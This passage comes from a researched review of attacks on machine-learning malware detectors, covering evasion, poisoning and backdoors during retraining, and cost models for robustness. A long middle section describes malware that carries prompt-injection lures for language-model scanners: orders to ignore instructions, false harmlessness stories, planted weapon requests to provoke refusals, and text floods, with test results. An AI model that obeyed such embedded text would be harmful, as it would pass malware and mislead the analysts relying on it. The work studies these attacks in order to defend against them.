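where $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ are the losses on old and new labelled files, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The last term, $\Omega$, measures how well a second network can tell old files from new ones by their features. Reducing it makes the model represent both in similar ways, so that what it learned from plentiful old labels also applies to new files.

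### Attacks on a detector that adapts every month

Research on drift and research on evasion have developed largely separately, according to *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026). In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied both together by attacking AdvDA, a drift-adaptive malware detector. Each month for five months, they retrained it on a fixed set of files from March to May 2024 and 500 randomly chosen new files, then tested it on the following month's malware. Between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before.

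The white-box attacker used PGD against each month's current model and succeeded every time. Retraining alone therefore gave no protection against an attacker with access to the current model, a case the intrusion study did not test. However, the attacker changed pixels in the image that AdvDA makes from each program, and did not have to produce a working program that would convert to the altered image.

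The black-box attacker did have to produce working programs. It used MalGuise, a tool that rearranges a program's control flow without changing what the program does, and saw the detector's score after each attempt. It succeeded against AdvDA 12.9% of the time, compared with over 90% against MalConv, the detector that reads raw bytes. Li and colleagues attribute the lower rate to AdvDA's image network, which they say is not very sensitive to small, local changes.

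They then added adversarial training to the monthly updates. The table shows each attacker's success rate and the share of unaltered malware that the detector caught. The white-box attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Attacks used in training | White-box success | Black-box success | Unaltered malware caught | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
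| Pixel changes up to 2/255, old and new files | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Pixel changes up to 8/255, old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Training on changes of up to 2/255 reduced the success of white-box attacks of the same size to 3.2%, but larger changes still succeeded three times out of four. Protection against one attacker did not carry over to the other. Adding MalGuise examples from old files to the training data barely improved robustness and left the detector missing more than two-thirds of unaltered malware.

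To compare the models fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught in its original form. These files were the easiest to detect, so attack success rates on other malware could be higher. The black-box results also varied between months, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points for the unprotected detector.

### Attacking the classifier and the drift detector together

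Malware that the classifier accepts may still look unusual enough for the drift detector to send it to an analyst. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested an attacker who must evade both. Analysts examine the 500 most unusual files in a month, out of 4,103 in the Android collection and 6,212 in the Windows one. The attacker knows 10% of the original training data, uses it to train substitute models, and looks for one set of additions that works on every malware file.

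In the evasion attack, the attacker makes these additions to malware. In the poisoning attack, called a backdoor, the attacker first makes the same additions to harmless programs and uploads them to a collection from which the defender takes training samples. The attack doesn't need false labels. Analysts correctly label the programs harmless, so the retrained classifier learns to associate the additions with harmless software. The attacker then makes the same additions to malware.

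The table shows how often Android malware fooled the classifier alone, using additions calculated on a substitute classifier.

| Features the attacker may add | Evasion | With 4,000 poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| 200 | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 98.9% | 99.98% |

Poisoning helped the attacker most when they could add only a few features, since larger additions already fooled the classifier without it. But on Windows malware, when the attacker calculated small changes using a substitute for CADE's network, poisoning reduced the attack's success rate from 78.5% to 73.7%.

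Against the classifier and the drift detector CADE together, the attack's success rate could fall as the changes to the files grew, because the altered files no longer resembled anything in the training data. Transcendent behaved differently when it used the same kind of compressed representation. It measures distance from the boundary between the classes, so it can classify a file far on the harmless side as typical even if that file is unlike any real program.

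More poisoned samples could also reduce the combined success rate, because CADE's network has to keep files distinguishable after compressing them and the space around the centre of the harmless class is limited. In one Windows test, the altered malware's average distance from that centre rose from 1.15 with 100 poisoned samples to 2.33 with 1,000. With some other substitute models the distance fell or barely changed, so a defender can't rely on this effect.

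In the experiments, every sample the defender adds comes from the attacker. The 4,000 poisoned samples would make up about 5% of the Android training set, and getting that many accepted among other people's uploads could be much harder. But the defender adds the files that look most unusual, so an attacker can design poisoned samples so that the drift detector flags them.

A tool that detects drift may not detect poisoning. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues found in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024) that methods designed to detect only drift or only adversarial samples missed the other kind. They propose altering each input slightly and measuring how much the model's scores change. This gave strong signals in preliminary tests on network traffic and Android malware.

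### Three rounds of retraining

In an invented example, a detector receives 1,000 malicious files a month, each of an old type A or a new type B.

| Round | Malware sent | Malware caught | Added to the next training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 A, 100 B | 855 A, 10 B | The 865 caught files |
| 2 | 300 A, 700 B | 294 A, 105 B | The 399 caught files, 300 missed B files and 200 harmless files from the attacker |
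| 3 | 300 A, 700 B, all with the attacker's additions | 200 in total | |

In round 1, the detector catches 95% of type A but only 10% of type B. The defender retrains on the files it caught, almost all of which are type A. The new model therefore catches 98% of type A but only 15% of type B.

The attacker learns which infections succeeded and switches mainly to type B. In round 2, the detector catches 399 files, less than half as many as before, even though it has become better at detecting both types.

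The defender now asks analysts to check the 500 most unusual files that the detector accepted. They find 300 malicious files of type B and 200 odd but harmless programs that the attacker uploaded. The analysts label all 500 correctly, and the defender retrains the detector on them.

The third model catches 95% of type A and 90% of type B, so it would have caught 915 files in round 3 if the attacker had changed nothing. But it has also learned that the additions in the 200 uploaded programs indicate harmless software. The attacker puts the same additions in every malicious file, and the detector catches only 200 malicious files. A test on ordinary held-out files would not have revealed the problem, because none of those files contain the additions.

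The detector would have stayed weak against type B without the second round's analysis. The labels were also correct, so the defender's mistake was accepting so many similar training samples from one source.

### When retraining helps the defender

Retraining makes an attack that depends on details of a particular model harder to sustain. If a defender retrains every 30 days and an attacker needs two days to obtain the model and prepare an attack, the attacker can use it for 28 days before the next update. With daily retraining, the model changes before the attack is ready. The attack may still partly work against the new model, as it did for the fully connected network, and retraining loses its advantage if the attacker can get each new model quickly.

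Retraining helps when defenders find the attacks they missed and label them correctly. It does little against changes in attack timing that evade successive versions of a detector, unless examples of those changes are added to the training set.

Retraining gives attackers a new route when they can influence what the model learns. Public malware collections accept files from anyone, and outsiders can send traffic to many networks. The risk grows if the detector labels its own training data to save analysts' time, because malware that fools it may enter the training set labelled as harmless. *ADAPT* (2025), which proposes such a self-labelling method for malware, describes defence against targeted poisoning as an open challenge.

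Defenders can check samples before each update, for instance by limiting how many come from one source. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of repeated updates with a check between tasks. Learning still converges in this model if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total, but that result does not cover an attacker who poisons a constant share of tasks. Checks also take time, and if they delay each update by a week, attackers have another week to exploit the current model.

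## Malware that addresses the language model reading it

The malware detectors described so far turn a file into numbers, and an attacker has to work out which changes to the file will lower the resulting score. Some newer systems also give parts of the file to a language model, which describes what the code appears to do and judges whether it is malicious. A malware author can try to mislead that model by including text in the file that addresses it.

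### How a language model examines a file

Security teams use language models mainly for triage, sorting files by how urgently someone needs to look at them. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives two commercial examples: VirusTotal's Code Insight, which summarises code for analysts, and Microsoft's Copilot in Defender, which analyses suspicious files.

The model can read a short script in full, but a compiled program is usually too long for its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Software therefore first extracts details such as the functions the program imports and any readable text inside it. The model receives these details with the analyst's question and returns a verdict, often with a confidence score and an explanation.

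These systems make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) cites comparisons that found frequent false positives and answers that changed between runs. Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* (2026) describes a study in which security professionals with generative AI did no better than beginners without it, and had trouble catching the tool's errors. An analyst who relies on a model's summary may therefore not notice that the file's author has influenced it.

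A conventional scanner applies a fixed procedure to each file, whatever the file contains. A language model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents as one text. It is trained to follow instructions, and it has to infer from wording and position which sentences come from the analyst. The model may therefore follow a sentence in the file that looks like an instruction. This is a form of prompt injection. Developers can put markers around the file's contents, but in tests by Nasr and colleagues, markers did little to stop adaptive attacks on agents.

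### False claims, refusals and floods of text

The simplest attack is to include text in the malware claiming that the file is harmless. The attacker may add an order to report the file as clean, but a well-trained model can recognise this as an intrusion because it conflicts with the analyst's request. The attacker may instead add a false explanation for the suspicious code. This does not conflict with the analyst's request, so the model can follow its instructions faithfully and still reach the wrong verdict because it has accepted false evidence.

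A malware author can also try to make the model refuse to analyse the code. Developers train language models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons. The malware author can put such a request in a comment, which does not affect how the program runs. The model may then decline to continue before it reaches the malicious code.

A refusal is not a verdict of harmless, so its effect depends on what the surrounding software does next. Suppose the model gives no verdict on a share $u$ of malicious files and catches a share $d$ of the rest. The system then catches

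$$(1-u)\,d+u\,e$$

where $e$ is the share of unanswered files that some other check catches. With $u=0.3$ and $d=0.9$, the system catches 63% of malicious files if it lets the unanswered ones through, and 90% if another check catches nine in ten of them.

An attacker can also overload the model with text. If the file is longer than the context window, the software has to cut it, and the model may never receive the malicious part. Even when everything fits, a few malicious lines are harder to find among thousands of ordinary ones.

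### What attackers have tried

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early malware sample from June 2025 whose author had included an order to ignore earlier instructions. The order failed against some of the models the researchers tried, and the program looked like an experiment or an isolated component.

Cisco Talos, the networking company Cisco's threat-research group, has since collected many more. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, October 2026) examines 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The oldest family, FRUITSHELL, is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A two-line comment at the top tells AI systems that the script only generates prime numbers, but it contains no code to generate them.

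Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four separate actors. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one lure to a named instructor of red teams, which test an organisation's security by attacking it. The lure appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild. Copying a comment takes almost no skill, so a lure's spread is weak evidence that it works.

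According to Fetterman, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. A typical lure presumably did worse, and the test runs do not measure how often lures have got malware past products in use. Talos found its samples by searching for such text, so its count of 84 does not measure what share of malware contains it.

In August 2026 the security company ESET reported an attempt, which it named GuardBreaker, to provoke a refusal from a language model reading malware. A script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine contained a request for help with building a nuclear weapon. The script was meant to install MATCHBOIL, a malware downloader that only this group uses. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* adds that the group usually targets the transport and energy sectors.

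In its September article *GuardBreaker*, ESET infers from the comment that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. That inference fits the group's other recent attacks, in which its malware checked whether analysis tools were running. But ESET does not identify any scanner that stopped reading because of the comment.

The Hades campaign of June 2026 used malicious packages on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. ESET summarises the findings of two security companies. Socket found fabricated system instructions and text meant to trigger a refusal, both placed ahead of the malicious code. StepSecurity found an instruction to ignore that code and report the package as clean. In an unrelated package for JavaScript developers, researchers found one short phrase repeated tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill a language model's context window.

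The headline of Ferreira (2026), *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, goes further than this evidence. ESET summarises findings about text inside the packages and describes that text as an attempt to interfere with scanners. To show that a lure worked, investigators would need a record that a product had passed the file, and a test showing that it would have flagged the same file without the lure. Such records may be rare even if lures often work, because a scanner that misses a file raises no alarm.

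### Cloudflare's experiment

Cloudflare, which runs websites and small programs for its customers, tested the effect of lures. In March 2026 its researchers found a script for tunnelling internet traffic that contained thousands of lines of multilingual notices to AI reviewers. For its *Threat report* (2026), published in April, they took 100 scripts already confirmed as malicious or abusive, about half of them for phishing. They inserted between one and 1,000 similar notices at random points in the code and submitted the scripts to seven language models, making 18,400 calls in total.

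The models flagged an average of 67% of the scripts before the researchers added any lures. Script size mattered far more than the lures did.

| Size of script | Scripts | Flagged with no lures | With 1 lure | With 20 lures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
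| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

For scripts over 3 MB, the detection rate was between 12% and 18%, with or without lures. No model could take in more than about 2.8 MB, so none received a whole script of that size, and some may have missed the malicious code because the software had cut it off. Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious code that did fit, when ordinary library code surrounded it.

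Cloudflare also found that detection fell to 53% when lures made up less than 1% of a file. It presents this as the range in which lures work best, but file size probably explains most of the fall. A few notices make up a smaller share of a large file, so the group below 1% contains a disproportionate number of large files, which the models often missed anyway. Without any lures, the models flagged only about 51% of the 64 largest scripts.

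The results for each model support this reading. With 20 lures in every script, the seven models averaged 67%, compared with 68% without lures. One of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67%, but another rose from 65% to 75%, and the three most advanced stayed level or rose slightly.

With 1,000 lures per script, the average detection rate rose to 75%, and five of the seven models flagged more scripts than before. Detection reached 98–99% when lures made up more than a quarter of the file. However, those files were probably mostly small, and the models already flagged 94% of the smallest scripts without lures.

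At this volume, two of the advanced models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal. Cloudflare left malformed answers out of its figures for each share of lures, so a system that let through files that got malformed answers would catch fewer than Cloudflare reported.

The experiment included no harmless scripts, so it gives no false positive rate. Cloudflare does not name the models, which prevents others from repeating the test. The stated design of 100 scripts in 23 versions for seven models would take 16,100 calls, but Cloudflare reports 18,400 and does not explain the difference.

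### False explanations and adaptive lures

The notices in Cloudflare's experiment were generic, but Choi and colleagues at 78ResearchLab in Seoul tested a false explanation tailored to the malware's visible behaviour. They added a small section of text to malicious Windows programs, claiming that each program was part of a legitimate security product. Security products also monitor the keyboard, watch other programs and send reports to a remote server, so the claim gave an innocent reason for behaviour that would otherwise look suspicious.

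Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 35 of 50 malicious programs as malicious in their original form. With the false story added, it classified 30 of those 35 as harmless. A direct instruction to classify the program as harmless changed none of the 35 verdicts. A less specific story, which presented the file as an academic sample without explaining its behaviour, succeeded 40% of the time.

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 judged none of the 35 altered programs harmless, but GPT-5.5 Pro gave 71% of them a verdict milder than "malicious", and Claude Opus 4.7 gave 43% such a verdict. These figures may overstate the attack's effect, because Choi and colleagues chose the programs based on Gemini's original verdicts, and the other models may already have been unsure about some of them. A milder verdict can still help an attacker if analysts work through the most serious alerts first.

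The story worked less well on Linux malware. Gemini classified 16 of 40 altered programs as harmless, and the other two models' verdicts hardly changed. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the Linux samples not looking much like a security product, as many resembled software for taking over household devices. The sample sizes were small, and the researchers assumed that the altered programs still worked because the executable code was unchanged, but did not run them to check.

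Cisco, ESET and Cloudflare all sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in the threats they describe, and much of their data is private. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), a separate paper from Northeastern University with the same title, studied the same weakness in language models that look for security flaws in source code. One fixed false comment misled the four detectors in 3% to 17% of cases, while comments adapted to each detector's explanations succeeded in more than 90%.

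Those detectors used small or fairly old models, and finding flaws is a different task from recognising malware. The gap still matters for interpreting the other results, because the copied comments Talos found and the notices Cloudflare inserted are fixed texts. Tests of them are therefore static and probably understate what an attacker could achieve by revising a lure.

### Readable text as a signal

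A numerical perturbation is hard for an analyst to recognise, because thirteen changed bytes in a PDF or an extra import in a Windows program could have an ordinary cause. But a lure has to be readable when it reaches the model, so a person or a search program can read it too. Fetterman concludes that lures are always detectable, and Talos looks for them with CAIRN, a tool that searches the text and metadata extracted from files.

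A lure can be evidence of malice because harmless software has little reason to reassure an AI reviewer. Suppose lures appear in 1% of malicious files and 0.01% of harmless ones. Finding one then multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by 100. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, a file with a lure has about a 9% chance of being malicious, which justifies a closer look but not automatic blocking. This result depends heavily on how often lures appear in harmless files. Cloudflare warns that legitimate AI applications may contain similar instructions, and a defender would have to measure how often they do.

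A lure can therefore leave the attacker worse off. For example, malware might get past the model 20% of the time without a lure and 35% of the time with one. If a separate search finds a share $s$ of all lures and blocks those files, malware with a lure gets through with probability $0.35(1-s)$, which is below 20% once the search finds more than about 43% of lures.

The number of lures a search would find depends on what it looks for. The comment in FRUITSHELL is easy to find because others copied it exactly. But McHugh points out in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) that attackers can word the same instruction in many ways and a model will act on all of them, so matching known strings is a weak defence. He proposes classifying injections by the attacker's goal.

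False explanations are even harder to detect because they can look like the product information in ordinary software, so readers may see the text without realising that it is a lure. To be convincing, however, the details have to agree with one another and with the program. In small pilot tests by Choi and colleagues, contradictory evidence led the model to conclude that the file was masquerading as something else, and the model identified repeated legal text as padding.

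The same change can also work as a numerical perturbation. After Choi and colleagues added their text, Windows Defender missed 10 of the 39 programs it had previously detected. They attribute this to changes in the files' structure, not to the meaning of the text. Removing the false story only from the language model's input would therefore leave this second effect in place.

### Remedies and possible responses

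Fetterman recommends building systems that treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as instruction. This addresses text that orders the model to report a file as clean, but an attacker can instead supply a false explanation, which the model would still treat as evidence. Choi and colleagues tested a system prompt that described all text in the file as attacker-controlled and required the model to verify any claims. With this prompt, the share of programs that Gemini judged harmless fell from 83% to 43%. The false explanation had not been revised to get around the new prompt, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

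They propose that software should check claims before the model reads them. It could verify a program's digital signature, for instance, and label each claim for the model as confirmed, refuted or unresolved. They did not test this. An attacker could respond by obtaining a real signature, which shows who signed a program but not whether the signer is honest. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a malicious recipe application that carried a signature from a named company, whose certificate has since been revoked.

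Another option is to remove comments before analysis, which doesn't change what a script does and which Cloudflare calls trivial but highly effective. The attacker can then move the message into variable names or into text that the program appears to use. Cloudflare therefore also suggests replacing variable names with neutral ones, but removing all readable text would hide useful evidence, such as the web addresses a program contacts. Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that removing claims that could not be confirmed from the code reduced the attack's success to below 3%, but they tested this with comments written for undefended detectors. The software should record any text before removing it, because a message meant to mislead the model is itself a sign of an attack.

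If text in a file provokes the model to refuse, the system needs a different rule, which is never to treat a missing or malformed answer as a pass. It could send the file to an analyst or run it in isolation. An attacker could exploit this rule by uploading harmless files that provoke refusals. Suppose analysts can check 200 files a day and normally receive 20. If an attacker adds 2,000 decoys and the analysts choose at random, each malicious file has only about a 10% chance of being examined that day. ESET similarly warns that attackers could cause delays by steering AI agents towards actions that need human approval. An automatic second check reduces the risk of overwhelming analysts, as does grouping files that contain the same lure.

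Long files need a similar rule, because a verdict of harmless means little if the model received only part of the file. The software can report what it cut. Cloudflare recommends selecting the working code first and setting aside standard library code. An attacker could then hide malicious lines inside a library, so the software would have to compare each library with a genuine copy before leaving it out.

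Using several models helps when they fail on different files. None of the 35 altered programs would have passed a system that required all three models tested by Choi and colleagues to judge a program harmless. But the researchers did not revise their text to deceive all three at once, as an attacker who could query every model might. Requiring agreement also adds false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 2% of harmless files and the errors are independent, the three together wrongly flag almost 6%. Juraj Janosik, who heads AI at ESET, told Help Net Security that some checks without complex AI models, such as running the file in isolation, may be cheaper and more reliable. A lure in a comment does not affect a check that only observes what the program does.

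## Whether the model itself must be robust

If running a file in isolation catches malware that a model has missed, the model may not need to withstand every attack. The case for a robust model rests on three premises:

1. Attackers gain by evading the model.
2. They can evade it at a tolerable cost.
3. Other safeguards do not make up for the loss.

Even if all three hold, hardening the model makes sense only if it costs less than the attacks it would prevent, so the answer can differ between detectors.

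### What an attacker can afford

A delivered scam or an undetected infection can earn money, so the first premise is true of most security models. It is less clear that attackers need sophisticated methods. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) points out that malware authors can use packing, which hides a program's contents until it runs. The paper considers packing easier than computing an adversarial example and claims that it evades all modern antivirus systems. That is probably too strong, because packing can itself look suspicious. Packing is also a change that makes a detector err, so it is a reason to defend against more than computed perturbations, but it does not show that robustness is unnecessary.

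The second premise depends on the attacker's budget. Suppose a successful attack earns $500 and each attempt costs $5. If 2% of attempts succeed, an attempt earns $10 on average and the attacker makes a profit. If 0.5% succeed, it earns $2.50 and the attacker loses money. The break-even success rate is

$$\frac{\text{cost of an attempt}}{\text{gain from a success}}=\frac{5}{500}=1\%$$

Partial robustness can therefore be enough. A defence that cuts the success rate from 2% to 0.5% makes the attack unprofitable, even though one attempt in 200 still works.

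This reasoning applies to criminals who want money and have many possible victims. But a state that values access to one network at $5 million would gain $25,000 on average from an attempt with a 0.5% chance of success. Development costs also matter. An attacker who spends $10,000 developing a method that succeeds 2% of the time needs 2,000 attempts to recover the money, so a method that works against many targets is a better investment.

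Attackers also need access to the model. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI. Only 4.1% described a system that met the conditions for white-box evasion by an outsider. When the outsider did not need access to the model itself, the figure rose to 34.6%. Of the participants, 36.5% allowed outsiders no queries, about 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and about as many set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that black-box attacks in research most often need.

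These figures suggest that the second premise fails for many AI systems. But only 13.7% of the participants' companies worked in cybersecurity, and the survey counted a company's clients separately from outsiders. Someone who buys an antivirus product to attack it is a client, so the survey may understate attackers' access to such products.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents can probe thousands of targets and adapt to each at almost no additional cost. Attackers could then profit from targeting unusual or custom-built systems that used to require too much manual work. The agents would not have to be expert hackers, because attackers could afford many failed attempts.

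This argument is about cyberattacks in general and includes no measurement of what it costs to evade a classifier. Experiments give it some support. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues used language models to revise injected instructions and often succeeded within a few dozen queries. This shows that software can adapt an attack when it gets feedback, but the number of queries does not measure the attack's cost in money.

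If automation cut the cost of an attempt from $5 to 5 cents, the break-even success rate would fall from 1% to 0.01%. A defence that let through 0.5% of attempts would no longer keep the attack unprofitable. However, some of the cost may be for things AI does not make cheaper, such as stolen accounts or new web addresses. If those make up $4 of the $5, the break-even rate cannot fall below 0.8%.

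### Why the defender moves first

The success rate also depends on how attackers respond to the defence. An email provider must deploy a filter before spammers can test messages against it. In game theory this is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower observes it and responds. The leader does best by working out the follower's response to each option before choosing.

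In an invented example, an attacker earns $100 from each success and can spend $20 to adapt an attempt to the filter. Unadapted attempts cost nothing.

| Filter | Unadapted attacks missed | Adapted attacks missed | Attacker's best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 60% | Adapt, for an average profit of $40 instead of $1 | 60% missed |
| B | 5% | 10% | Do not adapt, for a profit of $5 instead of a loss of $10 | 5% missed |

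Filter A does better on a fixed set of old attacks, but a defender who anticipates the reply chooses filter B.

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, use this kind of game to train classifiers. In simplified notation, the defender solves

$$\min_w\;\max_{\theta\in S(w)}F(w,\theta),\qquad S(w)=\arg\min_\theta f(w,\theta)$$

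Here $w$ is the classifier's weights, $\theta$ is the attacker's choice of what data to generate, and $F$ and $f$ are the defender's and attacker's losses. The set $S(w)$ contains the attacker's best replies to the classifier. If several replies suit the attacker equally well, the defender plans for the most damaging one. Benfield and colleagues report that their method predicted later spam and fake reviews more accurately than an earlier game model by Brückner and Scheffer.

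The two losses are separate because the attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss. In Brückner and Scheffer's example, a fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, while a filter is meant to sort mail correctly, and these goals are not exact opposites. In the table, an attacker who cared only about getting past filter B would adapt and succeed 10% of the time. The attacker who wants a profit does not adapt, so the filter misses only 5%.

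Adversarial training corresponds to the simpler, zero-sum case, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) proves that adversarial training gives the leader's best strategy when the follower can make any change up to a fixed size.

An attacker who cannot observe the classifier cannot tailor an attack to it exactly. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) models this case with a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's choice is the best response to the other's. In its model of spam, fraud and intrusion detection, the defender should still minimise the worst-case loss, as in the Stackelberg game. Secrecy may make an attack harder, but in this model it gives the defender no reason to plan for a weaker attacker.

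### What hardening costs the defender

Hardening a model can be expensive if it makes the model flag more harmless files. Suppose a scanner processes 10 million harmless files a day and hardening raises its false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. False alarms would rise from 10,000 to 100,000 a day. At five minutes each, the 90,000 additional alarms would take analysts 7,500 hours a day to review. Even if software handled each additional alarm for $1, and each missed attack cost $500, the hardened model would have to stop 180 more attacks a day than the original to break even.

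Raff and colleagues compare the costs of an ordinary and a hardened model more generally. They are equal when

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_ap=c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_ap(1-A+z)$$

Here $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ is the drop in accuracy from hardening, and $p$ is the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error causes a loss of $c_n$, and a successful attack causes a loss of $c_a$. The formula assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the hardened model makes errors no more often on attacks than on other inputs.

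If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the equation simplifies to $z=Ap$. When the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points, leaving it above 94.05%. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Gmail's file-type model from 99% to 97%. By the same formula, it would be worthwhile only if more than about 2% of files were attacks.

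The acceptable loss of accuracy rises sharply when a successful attack costs more than an ordinary error. With the same 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs being attacks, it is 8.7 percentage points if an attack costs ten times as much, and about 48 points if it costs a hundred times as much. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. A lender can often recover money from an ordinary borrower approved by mistake, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad.

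The assumption about the hardened model favours hardening. If half of attacks still succeeded against it and both kinds of error were equally harmful, the acceptable loss would be only about half a percentage point.

Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. The increase was smaller when Li and colleagues hardened a Windows malware detector every month, with updates taking 3 to 77 times as long. For the slowest method, the loss of accuracy mattered more than the computing time.

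### Whether other safeguards make up the loss

Raff and colleagues would rather reduce the number of attacks than harden most models. They suggest requiring a credit card or a registered key before a service accepts queries, adding hand-written rules that are hard to subvert, and retraining the model so that prepared attacks go out of date. These measures are less useful for a product that attackers can buy and study on their own machines.

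They also recommend having experts carefully label a random sample of the model's inputs to estimate how common attacks are. If the experts found no attacks in a sample of 3,000, the defender could be 95% confident that attacks made up less than about 0.1% of inputs, as long as the experts would have recognised any attack in the sample. Ten million files could still contain almost 10,000 attacks.

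One proposed defence against poisoning is to digitally sign each training example and its label, which would reveal later tampering. Signatures would not stop attackers who upload poisoned files before labelling, as in the malware experiments where analysts labelled every poisoned file correctly.

To see whether measures like these would have been enough in practice, Raff and colleagues examined eight reported cases, mostly from ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US research organisation MITRE. They used six reasons for discounting a case:

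- The attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal.
- The attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal.
- Measures outside machine learning could largely have prevented it.
- Researchers had tested it only on prepared data, without considering the whole system.
- Researchers had attacked a realistic or real system, but it was unclear who would do so with malicious intent.
- Someone had reported the weakness to the victim, who then responded, and nobody had confirmed a malicious attack.

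The table shows how they assessed four of the cases.

| Case | Reasons for discounting it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Added text that got malware past Cylance's antivirus product | Reported to the vendor | Robust machine learning |
| Evasion of Proofpoint's spam filter using a substitute model | Reported to the vendor; would not achieve the attacker's goal | None needed, because other parts of the system still worked |
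| Fraud against a Chinese tax office using faked faces, with losses of $77 million | Preventable by other means | In-person registration and cryptographic keys |
| A sound that misleads a voice-recognition login | Tested only in research; preventable by other means; would not achieve the attacker's goal | Accept only registered devices |

The tax office case is good evidence for the cheaper measures, because criminals took the money and a stronger identity check would probably have stopped them. Prior disclosure is a weaker reason to discount a case. The vendor had a chance to respond before anyone confirmed a malicious attack, but criminals might otherwise have exploited the weakness. Raff and colleagues also left out attacks that people carried out without algorithms. That makes sense for a study of automated attacks, but phishers who blur a logo by hand are also adapting to a defence.

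Other safeguards are enough only if they stop most of the attacks that evade the model, and they may stop a much smaller share of these than of ordinary attacks. In the earlier budget example, the attack loses money if fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. Suppose the attacker evades the model 40% of the time. If the other safeguards stop 98% of the attacks that get past it, 0.8% of attempts succeed, so the attack loses money even though the model is weak. If they stop only 90%, 4% succeed, and the defender would have to reduce evasion of the model from 40% to below 10%.

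Layers also help by forcing attackers to make more attempts. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and found that attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew every software component and the model's parameters. It therefore recommends that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. It also suggests using models that check one another, and adding guards around a model instead of retraining it, because other software may depend on the distribution of its outputs.

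However, they often traced vulnerabilities to the code that combined several models' outputs, so an extra layer can add its own weakness. They expect these mitigations to work for only a limited time.

Security vendors generally did not regard attacks on their models as a significant threat, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. This was because they used the models in limited roles alongside other tools, and because most laboratory attacks on malware classifiers either broke the malware or failed against other checks. Some published attacks, however, had already avoided breaking the malware. Pierazzi and colleagues, for example, had altered Android malware and confirmed that the apps still started.

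Defenders can also combine a partly robust model with other layers. Hoffman gives the example of Microsoft's antivirus service, which used three monotonic models alongside other kinds of detector. A monotonic model's score cannot fall when an attacker adds content, so these models deal with one family of attacks. The other detectors can compensate for the monotonic models' lower accuracy.

### Malware and fraud detection

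Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building robust models, but make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, banks, and commercially successful companies whose models become part of other companies' software. They consider robustness most useful when a data theft has exposed a model, or when a company ships a model to users who can take it apart.

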